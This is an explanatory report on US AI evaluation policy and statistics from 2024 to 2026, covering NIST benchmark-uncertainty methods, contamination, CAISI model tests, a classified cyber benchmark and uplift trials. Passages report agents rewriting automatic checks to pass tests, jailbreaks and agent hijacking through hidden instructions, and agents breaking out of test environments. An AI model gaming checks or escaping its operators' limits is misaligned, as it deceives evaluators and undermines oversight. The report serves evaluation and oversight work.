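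Errors in answer keys were a particular problem for measuring predictability, because an agent that confidently gives the right answer looks overconfident if the key is wrong. Removing tasks with known grading errors from τ-bench, a customer service benchmark, raised predictability scores for almost every agent. In transcripts from the same benchmark, the most common rule violations were incorrect charges and refunds, a pattern that a total score would not have shown.

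The researchers called their findings preliminary and said they had used few benchmarks. The models are also at least a year old. But a single run cannot distinguish the two agents in the example above, so the case for repeating each task holds whatever the trend in reliability. The draft already covered repeated trials, mainly as a way to trade cost against uncertainty. The researchers wanted to make them a basic requirement, which would multiply the cost of every test.

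NIST does not seem to have replied publicly, and CAISI had said it did not plan to publish the comments. The international network did refer evaluators to the Princeton team's paper on agent reliability, in a list of topics that its guide does not cover.

### How far a benchmark score can be trusted

In February 2026 NIST published a more mathematical companion, AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). It argued that evaluators often report a score without deciding what it measures. *Benchmark accuracy* is how well a model does on the questions in a benchmark. *Generalized accuracy* is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions that the benchmark represents. The best estimate of both can be the same number, but the uncertainty is different.

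Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions. A model always gets 60 of them right, and gets each of the other 40 right half the time. On average it scores

0.6 × 100% + 0.4 × 50% = 80%.

Two things could make a measured score differ from the model's generalized accuracy. The model might be lucky on the 40 questions where its answers vary, or the benchmark might happen to contain unusually easy questions. Write *p* for the model's chance of answering a given question correctly. The variance from luck is the average of *p*(1 − *p*):

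W = 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.10.

The variance between questions is the average squared distance of *p* from 0.8:

B = 0.6 × (1 − 0.8)² + 0.4 × (0.5 − 0.8)² = 0.06.

With *n* questions and *K* trials of each, the 95% intervals are approximately

benchmark accuracy: ± 1.96 × √(W / *nK*)

generalized accuracy: ± 1.96 × √(B / *n* + W / *nK*).

For 100 questions and ten trials each, these come to

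1.96 × √(0.10 / 1,000) = 0.020, or 2.0 percentage points

1.96 × √(0.06 / 100 + 0.10 / 1,000) = 0.052, or 5.2 points.

More trials shrink W / *nK* towards zero, so an evaluator can measure benchmark accuracy as precisely as the budget allows. They don't change B / *n*, so even with unlimited trials the interval for generalized accuracy would still be 1.96 × √(0.06 / 100), or about 4.8 points. Only more questions can reduce it further. If the evaluator collected the same number of answers, 1,000, from 1,000 different questions of the same kind, with one trial each, the interval would fall to about 2.5 points.

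The same formulas show how repeated trials can measure reliability. The table compares three models that all average 80% on 100 questions, with ten trials per question.

| Model | Benchmark accuracy | Generalized accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always gets the same 80 questions right | ± 0 | ± 7.8 |
| Always gets 60 right, and 40 half the time | ± 2.0 | ± 5.2 |
| Gets every question right 80% of the time | ± 2.5 | ± 2.5 |

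With one trial per question, an evaluator could not tell these models apart. The usual method, which divides the standard deviation of the results by √*n*, would give an interval of about ±7.8 points for all three. NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, explains that this interval is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy.

Keller and colleagues recommended a further method, *generalized linear mixed models* (GLMMs), which are common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. (The word "generalized" here has nothing to do with generalized accuracy.) A simple version gives each AI model an ability *a* and each question a difficulty *d*, and assumes that

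log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *d*.

A model with ability 2 would then have a 98% chance of answering an easy question (difficulty −2) correctly, an 88% chance on an average question (difficulty 0), and a 50% chance on a hard one (difficulty 2). The method is called "mixed" because it estimates a fixed ability for each model but treats the questions' difficulties as random draws from a larger population, usually with a bell-shaped distribution. Averaging *p* over that population gives the generalized accuracy.

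The extra assumptions can make the interval narrower, but they can also be wrong. The 100 questions in the example fall into two groups, so a bell curve would describe them poorly. Evaluators can check some of the assumptions against the data, and a bad fit may indicate a fault in the benchmark.

Keller and colleagues tested the method on 22 leading language models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge in many languages). The GLMMs and the simpler methods gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy, but the GLMMs' intervals were often narrower. On GPQA-Diamond, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A buyer could therefore see one model clearly ahead on the leaderboard without good evidence that it would score higher on a new set of similar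 questions.

The difficulty estimates also showed that chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were harder for the models than physics or biology questions. The question writers' difficulty labels, which ranged from hard undergraduate level to expert level, were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models, so evaluators cannot rely on the "expert" label to make a test harder for AI. Either different things are hard for models and people, or the labels are unreliable even for people.

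Two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard show why the split between W and B is useful. A set of models averaged about 83% on both "Penguins in a Table", which has word problems about small tables, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are valid. When a model repeated the same question, its results were more consistent on the penguin task than on the logic task, but they varied more from one penguin question to another than between logic questions. Separating these two kinds of variation is close to what the Princeton researchers wanted in AI 800-2, and NIST had published a method for it a month before they wrote.

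Generalized accuracy still covers only questions like those in the benchmark. Strategy 6 also called for measuring how a system performs when conditions change. No formula can calculate that from the existing questions, so measuring it requires collecting new ones.

### Cheating and monitoring

These intervals also rest on the assumption that a correct answer shows the ability the test is meant to measure. CAISI found that agents sometimes try to cheat on standard evaluations to get higher scores. For example, if a benchmark asks an agent to repair a program and scores the repair with automatic checks, an agent that rewrites the checks can get full marks without fixing anything. More questions and trials would make the score more precise without correcting this error. Evaluators can guard against cheating by restricting what the agent can reach during a test and by reading transcripts, which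 is another reason to follow the advice on transcripts in AI 800-2.

By the end of March 2026, NIST had also published AI 800-4, on monitoring AI systems after deployment. The subject comes from the newest line of Strategy 6, on auditing and monitoring, which the White House had left out of the Action Plan's section on evaluation. Monitoring can catch problems that a benchmark run before release would miss, for instance when hospital patients start asking a chatbot about a drug that went on sale after the test.

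## Blind tests, published model assessments and a classified framework, 2024 to December 2026

NIST's AI centre began testing individual models in 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to give NIST access to their major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

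### Which models the centre has tested

In late 2024 the institute and its British counterpart tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1, and published a report on each. In the Claude test, the institute's testers bypassed the model's built-in safeguards in most cases. In the o1 test, the institute used 40 public cybersecurity challenges. o1 solved 18 of them (45%) and the best comparison model solved 14 (35%), but a gap of four challenges is weak evidence about how the models would compare on other problems.

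Since 2025 the centre's published assessments have mostly covered Chinese models. NIST lists reports on several DeepSeek models in 2025, and on DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 in 2026. Anyone can download and run these models, so the centre doesn't need the developer's permission to test them or publish the results.

In its September 2025 DeepSeek report, for example, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, 13 of which measured performance. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost all of the performance benchmarks. The gap was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. One of the American models cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance.

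The differences in security were much larger. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a trick for getting a model to ignore its safety training, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as the leading American models. A buyer needs the underlying rates as well as the ratio, because 12 times could mean 12% against 1% or 60% against 5%.

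CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. The AI Action Plan had called for this measurement two months earlier.

CAISI's mandate includes promoting American AI, so it is not a neutral judge of American and Chinese models. This matters less for the jailbreaking result than for the choice of comparisons. Other researchers can download R1-0528 and try the same kind of attack, but they can't tell which comparisons CAISI considered and left out.

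The public record on American models consists mainly of the two reports from 2024 and the comparison scores in reports on Chinese models. NIST lists another joint exercise with the British institute in 2026. In May 2026 CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which greatly widened its access. More access does not necessarily lead to more published results. The Congressional Research Service noted that the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

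Some of the centre's work is for government buyers. It has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the main federal purchasing agency, to support evaluation during procurement for USAi, a platform through which agencies use AI models. In October 2026 the data company Scale released DualChem, the first benchmark from its partnership with the centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) says the benchmark is meant to help agencies judge the risk of AI models in chemistry. This risk is hard to measure because questions about pesticides and nerve agents can draw on the same knowledge.

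DualChem resembles an entry in the catalogue of government-validated tests called for in Strategy 6. But a partnership does not by itself validate a test, and Scale also sells data to companies whose models such a benchmark would evaluate.

### Hidden test data

Developers train models on text from the internet, which includes the questions in public benchmarks, so the training data may also include the answers. Researchers call this problem contamination, and better statistics cannot fix it.

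Suppose a benchmark has 200 questions, and 50 of them were in model A's training data. A answers those 50 from memory and gets 60% of the other 150 right, which is 90 questions. Its score is

(50 + 90) ÷ 200 = 70%.

Model B has seen none of the questions and scores 65% on the public benchmark, five points below Model A. On new questions of the same kind, however, B would lead by five points.

In July 2026 NIST launched AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a programme that avoids this problem by keeping the test data secret. NIST describes it as a "sequestered testbed environment" for researchers. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported that NIST would use exclusive data to grade models. The first phase covers quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance* (Bennet, 2026).

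The idea comes from the same tradition as NIST's face recognition tests, but language models are harder to test blind. Many of the strongest language models run only on their developers' servers, so an evaluator has to send the questions to the developer. NIST would need either a promise that the developer won't keep the questions or a steady supply of new ones.

Secret test data can also leak through the scores. A developer who submits 100 versions of a model and keeps the one with the best score has partly fitted the model to the hidden test, even without seeing the questions. The face recognition programme limits this by restricting how often developers may submit.

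AITE is the clearest federal response so far to Strategy 6's call for testbeds, though a partial one. Its blind tests give researchers a score on data they can't see or experiment on. Scores are enough to compare models, but to learn why a model fails on certain patients' genomes, researchers would need to examine the cases it got wrong. It is also unclear from the choice of domains whether NIST will measure anything besides performance, such as privacy or fair treatment.

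### A test for each organisation

A hospital can't use a genomics test to choose a chatbot for its patients. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft NIST published in August, is meant for such organisations. An organisation starts from what it wants to find out and follows a four-stage method to build its own assessment, called a TEVV-Athlon (from TEVV and "decathlon"). The assessment puts an AI system through "Events" and applies "Tools", which together produce data on "Blocks" connected to the concepts the organisation wants to measure.

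For the hospital, one event might be a session in which nurses pose as patients and ask about medicines. A tool might be a questionnaire or a program that checks the doses in the chatbot's answers. The data could then be used to assess two separate concepts, accuracy and ease of use, so a chatbot that was pleasant to use but gave dangerous answers would not score well on accuracy.

NIST meant the framework to cover everything from simple statistical models to agents. As with the AI RMF, that breadth makes results hard to compare between organisations. The draft is more useful to an organisation checking whether a system suits its own purpose than to a buyer comparing suppliers' claims.

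The subject also remains unsettled. In a comment period that closed on 6 October, NIST asked the public how to define testing, evaluation, verification and validation, more than three years after Strategy 6 called for precise common definitions in AI.

### The classified cyber benchmark

The government has taken a very different approach to the most capable models. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out advanced cyber operations. NIST has only a consulting role, through the Secretary of Commerce.

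The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, whether a model has reached the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The order gives no other public definition, so an outsider can't work out which models qualify. TechTarget expected the process to focus on models that can find and exploit software flaws by themselves, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

A participating developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which might include banks or power companies. The developer and the government choose these partners together, and the partners can use the model to find weaknesses in their own systems before attackers have a similar model.

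The length of access was a compromise. A rejected draft from May had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The Congressional Research Service warned that the review might be too short to find some risks and that major developers might decline to take part. It also noted that the order provides no new money.

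A benchmark with a threshold has to be most reliable near that threshold. Suppose the NSA used 100 independent tasks and set the line at 50 successes. A model with a true success rate of 47% would still reach the line by chance about three times in ten. Its developer would face the extra review, while a competitor whose equally capable model scored lower would not. Repeated trials and more tasks would reduce such errors, but nobody outside the process can check whether the agencies use them.

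#### The case for a voluntary and secret process

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the order justifies voluntary participation by appealing to innovation. American companies lead the world in AI, and the administration argues that the government should work with them and avoid burdening them with unnecessary regulation. The order rules out using section 3 to create a mandatory licence or approval for releasing a model. Developers have their own reasons to take part, such as closer cooperation with the agencies that know most about foreign hackers.

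It is less clear how voluntary the process will be in practice. TechTarget suggested that companies selling to federal agencies or bidding for contracts may not feel free to refuse. The Congressional Research Service noted that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. A developer aware of this could reasonably expect trouble if it declined a request for early access.

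The White House did not explain in its fact sheet why the benchmark must be classified, but there are good reasons to keep some of it secret. Published tasks would end up in training data. They could also show attackers which weaknesses the government worries about most, and a developer that knew the threshold could tune a model to score just below it. The order also promises developers confidentiality and protection of their intellectual property, because few would hand over an unreleased model without them.

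These reasons justify hiding the tasks and perhaps the exact threshold, but they are weaker grounds for hiding the general method, the rules for choosing trusted partners or the number of models tested. NIST has kept the photographs in its face recognition tests secret for years while publishing its methods and every developer's error rates.

#### What is known of the finished framework

The White House said on 3 August 2026 that it had completed the voluntary framework. It did not release the document, the metrics or a starting date, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026).

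Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, filed a freedom of information request for the policy and then sued. In September the government released 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that officials had redacted nearly all the substance. The pages did show that Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, took part in the discussions. Protect Democracy's lead counsel argued that secret criteria invite corruption as well as mistakes that openness could prevent, and said the lawsuit would continue.

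The text of the order gives officials no power to block a model's release, so it does not support Marcus's description of the framework as a way of deciding which frontier models companies may release. But only the framework could show how the agencies treat a developer whose model worries them, which is a strong argument for publishing at least that part.

#### An outside check on the NSA

In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) made the more technical criticism that the director of the NSA both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it. With no outside expert involved, there is nobody to catch a mistake in the test. The criticism slightly overstates the director's power, because three bodies develop the benchmark together and the director has to consult others. Still, the NSA helps build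 the test and its director makes the final decision on the result.

The Federation proposed that a federally funded research and development centre assess the model and that the agencies keep the final decision. These centres are independent organisations that work for the government under long-term contracts. The Federation named several, including MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. They already have secure facilities and experts in AI and cybersecurity, and they do not depend on money from AI developers.

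It also recommended that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, so that a company could see whether it qualifies for early access. NIST could do this without revealing anything about the benchmark.

The proposal would probably improve the testing with a modest delay, but it would do less for public accountability. Although the research centres are independent of developers, they rely on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, for much of their work. Their findings would also presumably stay classified, so buyers and the public would have to trust two secret assessments instead of one.

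### When a test goes wrong

Testing capable agents can cause harm, for example if an agent breaks out of its test environment and acts on real computers. In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for such cases. The practices are for organisations that train or evaluate agents on long tasks with little human supervision.

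The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that undermine its operator's limits. The definition excludes cases where an attacker directed the agent, which would be ordinary hacking. Evaluators should watch for unexpected activity, check that their monitoring works, and keep the evidence. After an incident they should confirm that containment holds before restarting the agent, and they should notify the government and share information publicly.

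NIST documents now use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" because Executive Order 14434 changed the name in September 2026. The new term doesn't indicate how capable a system is. *USG Policy for the use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a notice from NIH, the federal health research agency, keeps the legal definition of AI and changes only the name, so a simple program that recommends films still counts as "super intelligence".

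### Measuring what people can do with AI

The centre published its newest draft, NIST SP 2400-801, *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, on 24 November 2026. Uplift is the improvement in people's own results when they use a model. It is closer to what an employer or a security agency wants to know than a benchmark result, which measures what a model does by itself.

The usual design is a randomised controlled trial, as in medicine. Suppose an energy company wants to know whether a chatbot helps technicians diagnose faults in wind turbines. Researchers recruit 200 technicians and assign 100 of them at random to use the chatbot, while the other 100 use only manuals and web search. Everyone gets the same faults, and graders mark the diagnoses without knowing who had the chatbot. If 60 of the technicians with the chatbot succeed and 45 of those without it do, the uplift is

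60% − 45% = 15 percentage points.

The chatbot alone might have diagnosed 75% of the faults correctly on a benchmark. The technicians with the chatbot did worse because some described the fault badly and others rejected a correct answer. An employer who looked only at the benchmark would miss both problems. The control group also provides a human baseline, which NIST noted in the AI RMF is often hard to establish.

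Separately from NIST, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) sets out standards for such trials. It takes four kinds of validity from the social sciences and adds a principle about transparency and repeatability. Each kind of validity corresponds to a way the turbine study could mislead.

*Statistical conclusion validity* is about whether the data can support the result. With 100 people in each group, the 95% interval for the uplift is approximately

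15 ± 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100 + 0.45 × 0.55 / 100) × 100 = 15 ± 13.7 points.

The true uplift could therefore be from about 1 to 29 points. Halving the interval would take 800 technicians, four times as many, whereas a benchmark evaluator can often add questions cheaply.

*Internal validity* means that the chatbot caused the measured difference. Random assignment makes the groups similar at the start, but people in the control group may secretly use a chatbot on their phones. If 20 of the 100 did so and succeeded 60% of the time, the control group's success rate would rise from 45% to 48%, and the measured uplift would fall to 12 points. This problem is growing because fewer people are willing to work without AI.

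A test has *construct validity* if its task represents the ability that matters. This is especially hard to show for dangerous abilities, since researchers can't ask volunteers to make a biological weapon. They have to use a harmless stand-in, as ARIA did with TV spoilers, and then argue that success at the stand-in predicts success at the dangerous task.

*External validity* is whether the result holds for other people, places and models. Students may gain more from a chatbot than experienced technicians do, or less if they can't spot its mistakes. Models also change quickly, so a trial that takes six months to recruit and run may end after the developer has replaced the model it tested. Evaluators could reduce costs by using benchmarks to screen new models and running trials only on those where a large uplift would change a decision.
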